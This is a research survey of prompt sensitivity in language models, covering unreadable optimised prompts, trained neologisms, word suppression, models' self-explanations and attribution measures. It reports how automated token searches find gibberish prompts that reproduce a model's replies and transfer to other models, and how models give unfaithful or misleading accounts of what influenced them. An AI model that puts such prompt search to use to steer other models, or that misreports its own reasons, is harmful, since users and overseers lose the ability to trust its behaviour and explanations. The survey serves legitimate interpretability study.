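*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) compared seven kinds of change to prompts in 11 models, measuring how far each change moved the model's internal activations. Within the Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, smaller models were more sensitive to changes in the second half of the prompt template, and larger ones, including some with only 3 or 4 billion parameters, to changes in the first half. Size therefore affected which part of the prompt mattered most, rather than simply making models less sensitive to wording.

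The experiment compares models of different sizes rather than different generations. Kozachek and Srivastava's pilot used two models of similar size, and the other recent experiments test whether wording changes a particular result. These experiments don't establish whether newer models are less sensitive to wording than older ones. A direct test would give several generations of one company's models the same checked paraphrases, measure how much each model's output varies across them, and subtract how much it varies when the same prompt is repeated.

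### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

Early results for the second prediction were also unpromising. In 2022, Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick tested models given a small amount of training on a task, with an instruction accompanying each example. They found that irrelevant instructions, and even some misleading ones, could work as well as good ones. Joel Jang and colleagues reported in 2023 that models struggled when prompted to give an incorrect example instead of a correct one.

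In Webson and Pavlick's experiments, the training examples also demonstrated the task, so the models could have learned it from the examples and ignored the instruction. This is the "either suffices" pattern from the removal experiments, in which changing one of two redundant parts of a prompt has no visible effect. The result therefore doesn't show that an instruction has no effect on its own. Instruction tuning has also become much more extensive since 2022, so the result is best treated as a finding about models of that time.

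### Changing the emphasis of an instruction

In a paper first posted in December 2025, Kim and colleagues describe experiments designed to measure the direction of a change. Their first experiment used pairs of sentences and varied a single instruction, which was neutral or stressed entailment, contradiction or uncertainty (the case where neither relation holds). The contradiction version was "Focus on whether the premise contains information that makes the hypothesis false."

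They used three measures:

- Frame sensitivity is the share of sentence pairs that received different answers under at least two of the four instructions. It was 57% for SmolLM2-1.7B, 24% for Qwen3-4B and 35% for Mistral-7B.
- Recall gain is the rise in the share of, say, actual contradictions that the model identified when the instruction stressed contradiction, compared with a neutral instruction. Averaged over the three relations, it was 18.0, 8.2 and 14.6 percentage points.
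- Bias shift is the rise in how often the model gave the stressed answer at all, whether or not it was correct.

The last measure shows most directly whether the answers followed the instruction's emphasis. The table gives it in percentage points:

| Relation that the instruction stressed | SmolLM2-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | +23.8 | +0.2 | −4.6 |
| Contradiction | +13.4 | +8.0 | +10.4 |
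| Neither | +26.6 | +16.2 | +23.6 |

Eight of the nine shifts were toward the stressed relation, though one of the eight was close to zero. If the models had only been unstable, shifts in either direction would have been equally likely.

Bias shift also helps to interpret recall, because a model could identify every contradiction by answering "contradiction" to everything. SmolLM2 did something similar when the instruction stressed entailment. It identified 99% of actual entailments but only 8% of contradictions, and its overall accuracy fell from 48% to 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. By contrast, when the instruction stressed contradiction, Mistral identified 45% of contradictions instead of 19%, and its overall accuracy rose from 62% to 71%.

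The instruction's meaning doesn't obviously call for a shift in the stressed direction, because the correct answer to each pair is the same whatever the instruction tells the model to focus on. A careful person who focused on possible contradictions might find a few they had missed, but would have no reason to see contradictions where there were none. When the instruction stressed uncertainty, Qwen's accuracy fell from 86% to 75%, and the share of contradictions it identified fell from 81% to 54%. The model was responding to something related to the words' meaning, but it was not following the instruction.

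Word association could explain much of this. An instruction that contains "makes the hypothesis false" could raise the probability of the label "contradiction" because the two often appear together. The paper's other two experiments make this explanation more plausible, because the effects were weaker when the instruction didn't point to a particular answer.

### Checking facts and answering questions

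In the second experiment, the models received a claim and a set of numbered sentences. They had to decide whether the sentences supported the claim, refuted it or gave too little information, and list the sentences they relied on. An instruction to focus on evidence against the claim made Mistral answer "refutes" 13.4 percentage points more often. It identified 30% of false claims, up from 11%, but only 38% of true ones, down from 71%. Qwen identified 92% of false claims with the neutral instruction and 94% with the instruction to focus on evidence against the claim. SmolLM2 identified no false claims under any of the four instructions.

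In another version, Kim and colleagues told the models to find the relevant sentences first and only then judge the claim. They scored the chosen sentences with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of chosen sentences that were correct with the share of correct sentences that the model chose. The instruction had little effect on the quality of the evidence. It raised the score by 0.026 for SmolLM2 and 0.020 for Mistral, and lowered it by 0.024 for Qwen.

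The third experiment used questions that require several facts. Some require a linking fact, such as where the director of a certain film was born, and others a comparison, such as which of two bridges is older. The researchers matched the instruction to the kind of question, telling the model either to find the link or to compare the two things. They multiplied the F1 score of each answer by the F1 score of its supporting sentences, so a model had to get both right to score well. Compared with a plain instruction to answer the question, the matched instructions changed this score by −0.003, −0.014 and −0.002.

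Kim and colleagues interpret the three experiments as a hierarchy in which it is easiest to change the criterion for a judgement, harder to change which evidence matters, and hardest to change how the model organises the whole task. But only the first set of instructions directly described all the possible answers, so word association could also explain the results. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of a kind of meaning from the effect of particular wording with a few handwritten prompts. They propose trying many paraphrases of each instruction, which would test the first two predictions in one experiment.

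In Kozachek and Srivastava's experiments with agents, by contrast, a clear change of meaning had almost no effect. Most employees would notice that "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing" points to the material and implies that there is work to do, while "Do what you want" does neither. Yet across nine models, agents produced a file or chose themselves a task in 19% of runs with the first instruction and 17% with the open-ended prompts. The models did respond to an explicit task. When the prompt asked for a short summary of the files, 86% of runs in the main experiment produced something.

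### Unreadable prompts that reproduce a reply

The prediction about nonsense has attracted the most attention, because researchers have found prompts that look meaningless and still work. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, asked whether a prompt has to be readable to produce a particular behaviour. They define the functional similarity of two prompts by the KL divergence between the distributions of whole replies that follow them. If p* is the original prompt, p its replacement and r a reply, then

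d(p*, p) = average of [log P(r | p*) − log P(r | p)] over replies r sampled after p*

A value of 0 means that the model would reply in the same way to both prompts. Suppose two sampled replies have log-probabilities of −40 and −50 after the original prompt, and −43 and −55 after the replacement. The differences are 3 and 5, so the estimated divergence is their average, 4. Unlike Liu and colleagues' distance, this measure sums the differences over the tokens of a reply instead of averaging them, and it samples replies only from the original prompt.

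The researchers took 100 instructions from a public dataset and sampled 100 replies to each from Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model. An automated search then changed the tokens of a candidate prompt step by step, keeping changes that made the sampled replies more probable. This is equivalent to minimising the divergence, because the term for the original prompt doesn't depend on the replacement. For comparison, they showed GPT-4 the replies and asked it to write a prompt that could have produced them.

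The search often found text that no person would write but that matched the original more closely than GPT-4's version. Two of the examples in the paper are:

| Original prompt | GPT-4's version | Divergence | Divergence of the unreadable prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Offer an opinion on the problems that could arise from using AI." | "What are some issues that might be caused by the use of AI?" | 14.0 | 4.3 |
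| "Name two ways to aerate soil." | "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" | 19.4 | 3.7 |

With natural logarithms, a divergence of 4.3 means that a typical reply to the original is about 74 times less probable after the replacement. For a divergence of 14.0, the factor is about 1.2 million. Averaged over a reply of 100 tokens, however, the divergences are only 0.043 and 0.14 nats per token.

The comparison with GPT-4 is less striking than it looks, because GPT-4 never saw the original prompts and so its versions aren't paraphrases in the strict sense. Its version of the soil prompt drops the number two and adds a garden, and both changes would affect the replies. GPT-4 also couldn't calculate the divergence, whereas the search used the replies' probabilities. A fairer test of the first prediction would compare the unreadable prompts with several careful paraphrases of the original.

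The search's result was closer to the original than GPT-4's readable suggestion for 92% of prompts when the search started from that suggestion, but for only 54%, close to an even split, when it started from arbitrary tokens. The unreadable prompt for the soil example, "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", still contains "aerate soil" and "ways".

### Trying the prompts on other models

Melamed and colleagues then gave 100 of the prompts, all from searches that began with GPT-4's suggestion, to other models. GPT-4 judged whether each reply answered the *original* prompt, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 3 (faithfully):

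| Model | Rated 3 | Rated 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 75 | 17 |
| Vicuna-7B, which the search used | 71 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 31 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54 | 38 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 | 59 |

The ratings measure something weaker than functional similarity, because a reply can answer a question faithfully without resembling the replies in the original sample. Still, the prompts' transfer to Gemini Pro, which comes from a different company, suggests that the search found more than quirks in Vicuna's parameters. Prompts that retain parts of the original text should transfer, since any capable model can use those parts.

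The researchers also tested whether only a few recognisable tokens in the unreadable prompts matter. They replaced one token at a time with a marker for an unknown token and measured the divergence this caused. The effect was generally larger in the unreadable prompts than in the originals, which contradicts the idea that most of the strange tokens don't matter.

### Keywords, filler and the last token

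Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined what individual tokens contribute. Their main experiment used 208 unreadable prompts of ten tokens each. Each prompt made the language model Pythia-6.9B produce exactly the same continuation as a passage from Wikipedia. They deleted tokens one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same, then tried 10,000 common alternatives in place of each remaining token.

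The tokens fell into four groups:

- The last token had a strong effect on the continuation and could hardly ever be changed. It usually led naturally into the first word of the continuation.
- Some tokens had no effect. The researchers could shorten 73% of the prompts, and those lost 2.6 of their ten tokens on average.
- Keywords had only a few possible substitutes, often with related meanings, such as "Iran" for "Tehran".
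- Fillers had many unrelated substitutes, but deleting them changed the continuation.

The fillers help reconcile these results with the earlier replacement test. The model's output can depend on there being a token at a position without depending on which token it is, and an unknown-token marker may be a poor replacement because it is itself unusual. The two tests also have different standards. A replacement can leave the most probable continuation unchanged while shifting the probabilities of many others, which would raise the KL divergence.

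Some replacements had the effect that their meaning would suggest. In a prompt whose continuation was about the largest city in Arizona, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed "Arizona" to "Canada". In a systematic check, however, the new token was closer in meaning to the changed word than to the original one in only 59% of cases, so this pattern is weak. Token order also mattered, since shuffling the tokens before the last one almost always ruined the continuation.

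The researchers could also delete 61% of the tokens in the original, readable Wikipedia passages without changing the continuation, often leaving text that reads like a telegram. Much of what makes unreadable prompts work may also apply to readable ones, as when the word "lack" acts as a request for brevity. The evidence for removable tokens is weaker for models trained as assistants. The researchers tested only one instruction-tuned model among the six, and they could shorten just 27% of its unreadable prompts.

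### Recovering the original content

A second reply tests whether models can use the information in unreadable text. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for garbled versions of a text that two small models could translate back into the original. They then gave the garbled text to other models and asked questions about it in ordinary English. Some questions were about invented entities, so that the models couldn't answer from memory, and others were simple maths problems.

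They also tried a cruder version, in which they only shuffled the words and inserted symbols:

| Questions and models | Original text | Shuffled words | Garbled text from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented entities, GPT-4o | 98% | 61% | 88% |
| Invented entities, average of five models | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Simple maths, GPT-4o | 95% | 25% | 53% |
| Simple maths, average of five models | 88% | 27% | 54% |

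None of the five models in the averages was used in the search, so the garbled text contains information that different models can use, and more of it than shuffled words do. It isn't equivalent to the original, though, because the models lost much of their accuracy on the maths problems, where the relations between the numbers matter.

Duan and colleagues found that leaving out a token from the original text tended to change the model's final activation more than leaving out an added one. The activations for the garbled text also became more similar to those for the original as the model processed the question, which suggests that the question helped the model relate the words to one another. They acknowledge as a limitation that the garbled versions inevitably contain words from the original. When they prevented the search from using those words, the results were significantly worse.

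This qualifies the claim in the paper's title. The strings depend heavily on words that people can read, even though they look like a separate language that only models can read. They also outperform shuffled words, which shows that the search adds something useful, perhaps by arranging related words and symbols so that models can reconstruct how they relate.

### Which explanation the evidence favours

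The transfer results, the keywords and the failed search without original words suggest that unreadable prompts work largely by conveying recognisable content in a damaged form. If so, they are poor examples of nonsense. The search also tries an enormous number of strings and keeps the ones that work, so its success doesn't show that an arbitrary meaningless string would have any particular effect. Tan and colleagues' meaningless marker is closer to a fair test of the third prediction, and it didn't reduce general misalignment, as predicted.

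Content doesn't explain everything, because some tokens that look irrelevant are necessary, and two prompts may produce similar output in different ways. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, compared handwritten and machine-generated prompts for retrieving facts, such as which continent a place is in. In the larger of two small models, the machine-generated text prompts were right 46% of the time and the handwritten ones 29%. But the two kinds activated largely different units inside the model. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 33 to 66 for prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 for prompts of different kinds.

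That difference was smaller in the larger model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, so it may not apply to much bigger ones. All the models in the unreadable-prompt experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and Rakotonirina and colleagues' detailed analysis covers no model larger than 12 billion parameters. These experiments are therefore weak evidence about how the leading models of 2026 would respond to the same strings.

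## Asking the model what the phrase does

The easiest way to find out what "in one sentence" does to a model is to ask the model. This works in any chat window, and the answer may include an effect nobody thought to measure. But the answer is also model output and can be wrong.

When a model explains an earlier answer, it runs a new computation on text that includes that answer. Nothing guarantees that this computation uses whatever produced the answer, as *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out. The model could construct a plausible story from the text, much as an outside reader could. People may do something similar. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people often lack direct access to the processes behind their judgements and explain themselves partly from general beliefs about how people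 make decisions.

A model's account of a phrase is a hypothesis about the phrase's functional meaning. Researchers can test it, for instance, by removing the phrase or replacing it with the model's description.

### Teaching a model a new word

A model can describe "in one sentence" well without knowing anything about its own behaviour, because it has read many requests for brevity. A word that no text has defined makes a better test. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) created such words by adding new tokens to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, and training only the embeddings of those tokens.

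Each training prompt was an ordinary question followed by "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap. It came with two replies, one that showed the target behaviour and one of Gemma's normal replies, and training adjusted the new word's embedding to favour the first. For one new word, all the target replies were a single sentence long. For other new words, the target replies were, for example, flattering or factually wrong. The training data never described the behaviour.

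The researchers then tested each word on 100 new questions and calculated how much of the behaviour it reproduced:

share recovered = (result with the word − normal result) / (training replies − normal result)

Gemma's normal replies averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence training replies averaged 1.2. With the new word, its replies averaged 1.9, so the share of the gap closed is (1.9 − 42.9)/(1.2 − 42.9), or 98%.

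Next, they asked Gemma what each word meant, both by requesting synonyms and by giving it a 12-question survey about what such replies are like, their tone and what instruction would produce them. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the survey answers into one long instruction. Finally, they replaced the new word with a synonym or the long instruction and measured whether the behaviour returned, a step they call plug-in evaluation. The first synonym in the table is the one Gemma gave most often.

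| Target behaviour | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long replies | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% ("voluminous") |
| Short replies | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% ("identical") |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% ("statement") |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% ("single") |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% ("unparalleled") |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% ("nonfunctional") |
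| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% ("tiny") |
| **Average** | **92%** | **83%** | **25%** | **39%** |

One row accounts for much of the synonyms' success. Without the single-sentence word, the average for the first synonym falls to 15%.

### How much of the description is Gemma's

The 83% for long descriptions doesn't all come from Gemma's ability to describe what the words do. None of Gemma's survey answers about the "like" word mentions frequent use of "like", although the answers are full of it. Gemini's instruction does mention this frequent use, and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini inferred it from how the answers were written rather than from what they described.

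The same may be true of flattery. Gemma's survey answers about what flattering replies were like described them once as almost robotic and overly formal, and twice as playful ways to avoid a direct reply. Its description of their tone, as warm and admiring, was more accurate. But its answers also complimented the user throughout the survey, and Gemini's instruction begins by telling the model to compliment the user.

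A high score doesn't guarantee a correct description either, because plug-in evaluation checks only the property that the researchers measure. The training replies for the "wrong" word contained factual errors, but the long description is an instruction to write random words or strings of characters. The judge model rated this random text as even more wrong than the training replies, so the description scored 127%, although the two kinds of reply would look very different to a user.

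Some of Gemma's synonyms seem to reflect the words that the new embeddings started from. Each embedding began as a copy of the one for "accurate" or "single". For the "like" word, which started from "single", Gemma gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". Its synonyms for the short-reply word, which started from "accurate", included "exact", "precise" and "accurate".

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) includes a control for descriptions of this kind. The researchers trained a few input vectors to help a vision-language model locate objects. When they asked the model what the vectors meant, it treated them like the blank spaces from which their training had started. They had more success when they had the model describe images with the vectors present and turned a summary of these descriptions into a written prompt. This prompt scored 12.5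 out of 100 for detection, compared with 14.7 for the vectors. The same procedure without the vectors produced a prompt that scored 12.2, so the vectors added little to the written prompt's performance.

### A synonym that people would not recognise

The best-known result from the new-word experiments came from an informal early trial in which the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the single-sentence word. Its output described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", gave a pronunciation, and listed "no", "lack", "absence" and seven others. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, reports that the researchers initially took "lack" as a sign that the method had failed.

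The prompt "Give me a lack answer" cut Gemma's replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the training replies. Asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, Gemma listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers and added "Repeat." The word also cut the median reply from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never received the new embedding, from 37 sentences to 4.

Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a self-description that people find odd or unrelated but that consistently produces the new word's behaviour in models. The blog post argues that "lack" describes the new word better than "single-sentence" does, because explicitly asking for a single sentence doesn't produce the same terse tone.

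The evidence for "machine-only" is weaker than the evidence for "synonym". Some people asked for "a lack answer" might well guess that something should be missing and write less. Like the unreadable prompts that retain recognisable words, "lack" may work partly through its ordinary associations. Gemma and Gemini are also both Google models, so a test on another company's models would be better evidence about machines in general.

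Gemma's explanation of the word was fabricated, but one of the synonyms it gave based on that explanation worked. A researcher who judged the answer by its plausibility would have rejected a correct prediction. A plausible synonym can also fail. "Detailed" is a sensible synonym for the long-reply word, but asking for a detailed answer made Gemma's replies slightly shorter.

### Influential words that models call irrelevant

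Researchers can also ask models about ordinary words whose effects they have already measured. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, studied the reasoning that models write before an answer. They measured each earlier word's leave-one-out effect on the next-token distribution. They called a word a pivot word if removing it changed the most probable next token, and either the old or the new most probable token was the one the model had written.

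They then showed the same model the problem and its working, with the pivot word marked, and asked whether deleting that word would change the next word. The correct answer was always yes. Across three benchmarks, two Qwen 3.5 models answered no in 31.3% to 79.7% of cases, and two Gemma 3 models in 10.7% to 46.4%. The larger model in each family was usually no better than the smaller one.

These rates show that the models missed many effects, but they do not measure how well the models separate influential words from others, because a model that always answered yes would make no errors on this test. The Gemma models may therefore be better than the Qwen models at identifying which words affect their own predictions, or they may just be more likely to answer yes whatever the word. Asking the same question about words whose removal changes nothing would distinguish these explanations.

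Three of the researchers also checked 150 pivot words that Qwen-3.5-4B had described as irrelevant, and judged 87% to be superfluous to that step of the reasoning. Only one person labelled each word, so the check doesn't measure how often two people would agree.

The people judged whether the word mattered to the reasoning, whereas the model had to predict whether its next word would change. Their agreement suggests that the model was also judging relevance as a reader would, rather than predicting its own behaviour. Verdicts from GPT-5.6 and a small Gemini model support this interpretation. They agreed with the models' own verdicts at 0.55 to 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, and human annotators agreed at 0.57 to 0.65. The models' verdicts about themselves seem to contain little that an outsider couldn't supply.

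### Flips between nearly tied words

In Jiang and colleagues' main example, Qwen-3.5-4B gave "complete" a probability of 14.4% and "significant" 12.1%. The model had classified the word "and", 17 words earlier, as irrelevant, but deleting it lowered "complete" to 8.5% and left "significant" at 12.1%, making "significant" the most likely word.

The word "and" clearly had an effect, since "complete" lost about two fifths of its probability, or 0.53 nats. But this loss caused a flip only because "significant" was already close behind. If "significant" had started at 5%, the same loss would not have caused a flip. If it had started at 14.3%, a loss of 0.2 percentage points would have been enough. The flip criterion therefore mixes the size of an effect with the initial gap between the top two tokens. The JSD is less affected by that gap. If all tokens other than "complete" count as one alternative,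 the JSD here is 0.004 nats, less than 1% of the maximum.

Whether such a flip matters also depends on how the software chooses tokens. At temperature zero, the text changes from "complete" to "significant". At temperature 1, the model would write something other than "complete" about 86% of the time even with "and" in place. The researchers didn't specify a temperature in their question to the models, so the right answer for a sampled reply is unclear.

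A flip between two nearly equally likely words can still have large consequences if they lead to different conclusions. A direct test would sample many continuations from each word and compare the final answers. Without that test, a flip shows that the word being studied has some effect, but it is weak evidence that the effect is important.

Models generally did better when a word had a larger effect. In a second analysis, Jiang and colleagues removed words from the prompt and measured the average change in log-probability per token of the whole response. When the change was at least 0.1 nats, models denied that the response depended on the word in 9.1% to 68.0% of cases. With a threshold of 0.3 nats, the rate on one benchmark fell from 68% to 40% for Qwen-3.5-4B and from 20% to 1% for Gemma-3-27B. Qwen-3.5-9B was an exception on maths problems, where its rate rose from 39% to 44%. These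 rates are hard to interpret because the question told the models that common words such as "the" and "and" are almost always filler, a hint that the researchers acknowledge biases the verdicts.

### Suppressing one of the words

If a word affects the response but contributes nothing to the reasoning, removing its influence might make the model more accurate. Jiang and colleagues tested this with a procedure that they call Online KV Suppression:

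1. The model answers the question.
2. The software scores each prompt word by how much its deletion changes the average log-probability of that response.
3. Starting with the highest score, the model judges whether the response depends on the word, and stops at the first word that it considers irrelevant.
4. The software sets that word's stored attention vectors to zero in every layer, and the model answers again.

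As with blocked attention, later tokens keep their positions but can't draw on the word directly. But here they may still get some information about it from other prompt words whose representations were computed while it was visible.

Over five benchmarks, average accuracy rose by 1.1 to 3.9 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest gain was on grade-school maths problems, where Qwen-3.5-4B improved from 72.3% to 81.2%. Alternative ways of choosing the word show what the model's judgement adds for this model and benchmark:

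| Word suppressed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.3% |
| Most influential word, whatever the model's verdict | 44.2% |
| Most influential word that the model considers necessary | 71.7% |
| Random word that the model considers irrelevant | 75.6% |
| Most influential word that the model considers irrelevant | 81.2% |

The most influential word is often a number that the problem needs, and the model's verdict protects such words. This protection is useful, but it doesn't require the model to know anything about itself. Accuracy was slightly higher still when GPT-5.6 (82.7%) or the small Gemini model (83.0%) supplied the verdicts.

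The gains may also come from lifting a limit on the length of a model's working, since longer working often helps with maths. The procedure suppressed words such as "sentences", "concise" and "short", which came from the instructions accompanying the questions. If so, it would be removing a meaningful instruction, much like "in one sentence", rather than a hidden influence from a meaningless word. Comparing the lengths of the two responses would help to settle this.

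Suppressing a word changed the final answer to 23.0% of the maths problems on which Qwen-3.5-4B found a word to suppress. It corrected the answer to 13.5% of these problems and made a correct answer wrong in 4.6%. The other changes replaced one wrong answer with another. A single word can therefore change the final answer, but the procedure picks words for their effect on the whole response, so this doesn't show that a different choice at an ordinary near-tie would do the same.

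### Admitting to influence and claiming it falsely

A fair test of self-description has to include phrases that made no difference. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave models quiz questions with a user's suggested answer, and asked them to end each reply by naming any information the answer relied on. To find out whether the suggestion had mattered, they asked each question four more times without it. A suggestion counted as influential if the model adopted it but gave the same answer in at most one of those four runs. It counted as non-influential if the model rejected it, or adopted it but gave the same answer in at least three of the four runs.

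Nine of eleven leading models acknowledged an influential suggestion in 1 to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference, so it was right about 35% of those. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two success rates, was 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest balanced accuracy among the eleven models was 66%.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on the models' own replies, with the final line corrected to match the removal test. This raised balanced accuracy from 49–80% to 85–90%. Part of the gain could come from learning to credit the suggestion whenever the answer matches it, which would also score well. But training also helped when the answer and suggestion agreed, where that shortcut is useless. In those cases, Qwen3-8B improved from 49% to 77%.

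The skill didn't extend to everything in the prompt. Qwen3-8B remained poor at recognising the influence of a note in the system prompt, and its score rose only from 62% to 63%. A version trained only on users' suggestions became worse at crediting the output of software tools, falling from 72% to 53%.

An accurate report also doesn't establish that the model used its internal workings to produce it. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) uses the term causal bypass for the possibility that a model learns to describe itself without using its internal signals. For instance, a model might learn that it tends to follow suggestions on obscure questions, which an outsider could also learn. Zhou and colleagues therefore claim only that the reports became more accurate.

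### Reports that change with the wording

Researchers in the experiments so far could compare a model's report with its measured behaviour. That is harder when the model reports a state such as confidence or frustration. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) instead tested whether such reports stay the same when only the wording around the task changes.

Four models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt and gave a new reason each time. They didn't know that the task was impossible. With each action, they had to describe their state and rate how aversive it was from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). In one condition, they could also use a tool described as resetting their "internal processing state" and recommended for "elevated processing strain". The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. In the control condition, the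 extra tool had a neutral description and returned a message that the system was working normally.

What stayed constant was the task. None of the 200 runs succeeded, with or without the tool. Yet the average rating fell by 1.17 points immediately after a model used the relief tool:

| Model | Relief tool | Neutral tool | Relief tool, with an instruction to ignore its wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 | Too few uses to tell |
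| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 | Never used the tool |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 | −2.41 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 | −1.12 |

The models chose when to use the tools, so they may have used them when their ratings were unusually high and likely to fall anyway. The neutral tool partly controls for this, though Opus and Gemini used it only about ten times each. For GPT-5.1, the difference between the two tools could easily be due to chance.

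Szeider also tested the tool's description and message separately. The relief description with a plain message lowered ratings by 1.29 points on average, as much as the full version. The relief message with a plain description had no effect on GPT-5.1, a smaller effect on Opus and Grok, and an equal effect on Gemini.

The instruction in the last column told the models to rate only their progress on the task and to treat words such as "strain" and "baseline" as cosmetic. It didn't remove the effect in Gemini or Grok. Gemini's larger drop is partly an artefact of how the analysis weights runs, and a simple average gives −1.71. Opus avoided the conflict by not using the tool.

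Szeider offers two explanations. The models may have written whatever fitted the story of a reset, or the tool's description may have changed their processing and they reported that change accurately, as a patient might after taking a placebo. Either way, the ratings are a poor guide to progress on the task. The experiment establishes that the description has a functional meaning, which is to lower the ratings. It doesn't test whether models recognise a phrase's effect, because nobody asked them whether the description had influenced their ratings.

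### Explanations that help to predict other answers

The most favourable evidence for self-description comes from decisions that depend on several facts at once. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models for yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and for an explanation of each. Five other models then predicted what the first model would answer in a similar case in which one or two facts differed, with and without seeing the explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

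gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%. They also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger models. This suggests that a model's explanation can contain information about its criteria that an outsider can't infer from its answer.

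Jiang and colleagues found no such advantage, but they asked whether one word would change the choice of the next token, and most of the words were ones that any reader would ignore. A model's account seems more trustworthy when it is about the considerations behind a decision, or when researchers have trained the model on the results of removal tests. Without such training, models have been unreliable about the effects of single words and about whether a suggestion changed their answer.

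Even models that are good at explaining their choices sometimes give misleading explanations. Depending on the model, 5 to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

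## Testing the measures against known answers

Removal, gradients, internal readings and the model's own account can each give a different ranking of the words in a prompt. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four measures to one sentence from a film review and one version of BERT. The word "eastwood" ranked top by gradient norm, somewhere in the middle by integrated gradients, and bottom by both gradient times input and LIME. LIME, like ContextCite, fits a simple formula to the results of random removals. A developer who suspected that the model relied on actors' names could have found evidence for or against this, depending on the measure.

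### Disagreements that are not errors

Two measures can disagree because they answer different questions, as leave-one-out effects and Shapley values do for redundant phrases. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, shows that this happens even within a single method. He applied integrated gradients to a small open model, OLMoE-1B-7B, as it answered 120 factual questions, and changed only what the scores were supposed to explain. He then computed the rank correlation (at most 1) between the resulting rankings of the prompt's tokens:

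| What changed | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit or log-probability of the answer token | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit or probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability or probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Whether the model's earlier output could receive credit | 0.63 | 0.56 |

A phrase that raises every token's logit by 1 has a large effect on the answer's logit and none on its probability, which explains the first row. In the third row, integrated gradients can rank the prompt's tokens differently for probability and log-probability. They average over a path along which the probability changes, so the two measures weight the points on the path differently. This result is more surprising, because at any one point the two gradients are proportional and would rank the tokens identically.

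The last row matters most for anyone studying a prompt. When a model has translated "The dog is black" as far as "Le chien est", those three French words help predict "noir", and so does "black". In Nguyen's experiment, the model's own earlier output received 29% of the total attribution, the question received only 25%, and most of the rest went to formatting tokens. Someone who used these scores to measure the prompt's influence would underestimate the effect of the question. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. To avoid it, a researcher can hold the earlier output fixed and divide the attribution among the prompt's tokens only.

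Many disagreements remain after researchers have settled on one question, and for those they need some way to tell which ranking is right.

### Deleting the top-ranked words, or everything else

The usual test takes the words that a measure ranks highest and checks whether the model's output depends on them. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that classify text, use two scores:

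comprehensiveness = f(full input) − f(input without the top words)

sufficiency = f(full input) − f(top words alone)

Here f is the probability of the model's original answer. Suppose it is 0.9 for the full input, 0.3 without the top words and 0.8 with only the top words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, because a low score means that the top words are nearly sufficient.

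Both scores depend on how many words count as "top", so DeYoung and colleagues also compute them with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens and average the results. They compare each measure with random scores because deleting half of a text usually changes the output, whichever half it is.

These tests can show when a ranking only looks sensible. On a dataset of medical trial reports, one model's attention weights matched the passages people had marked as evidence far better than the other measures did (0.51 on a scale up to 1, against less than 0.02). But their comprehensiveness was −0.002, about the same as for random scores. The model's answers apparently didn't depend on the passages with high attention weights, though the model was also a poor classifier.

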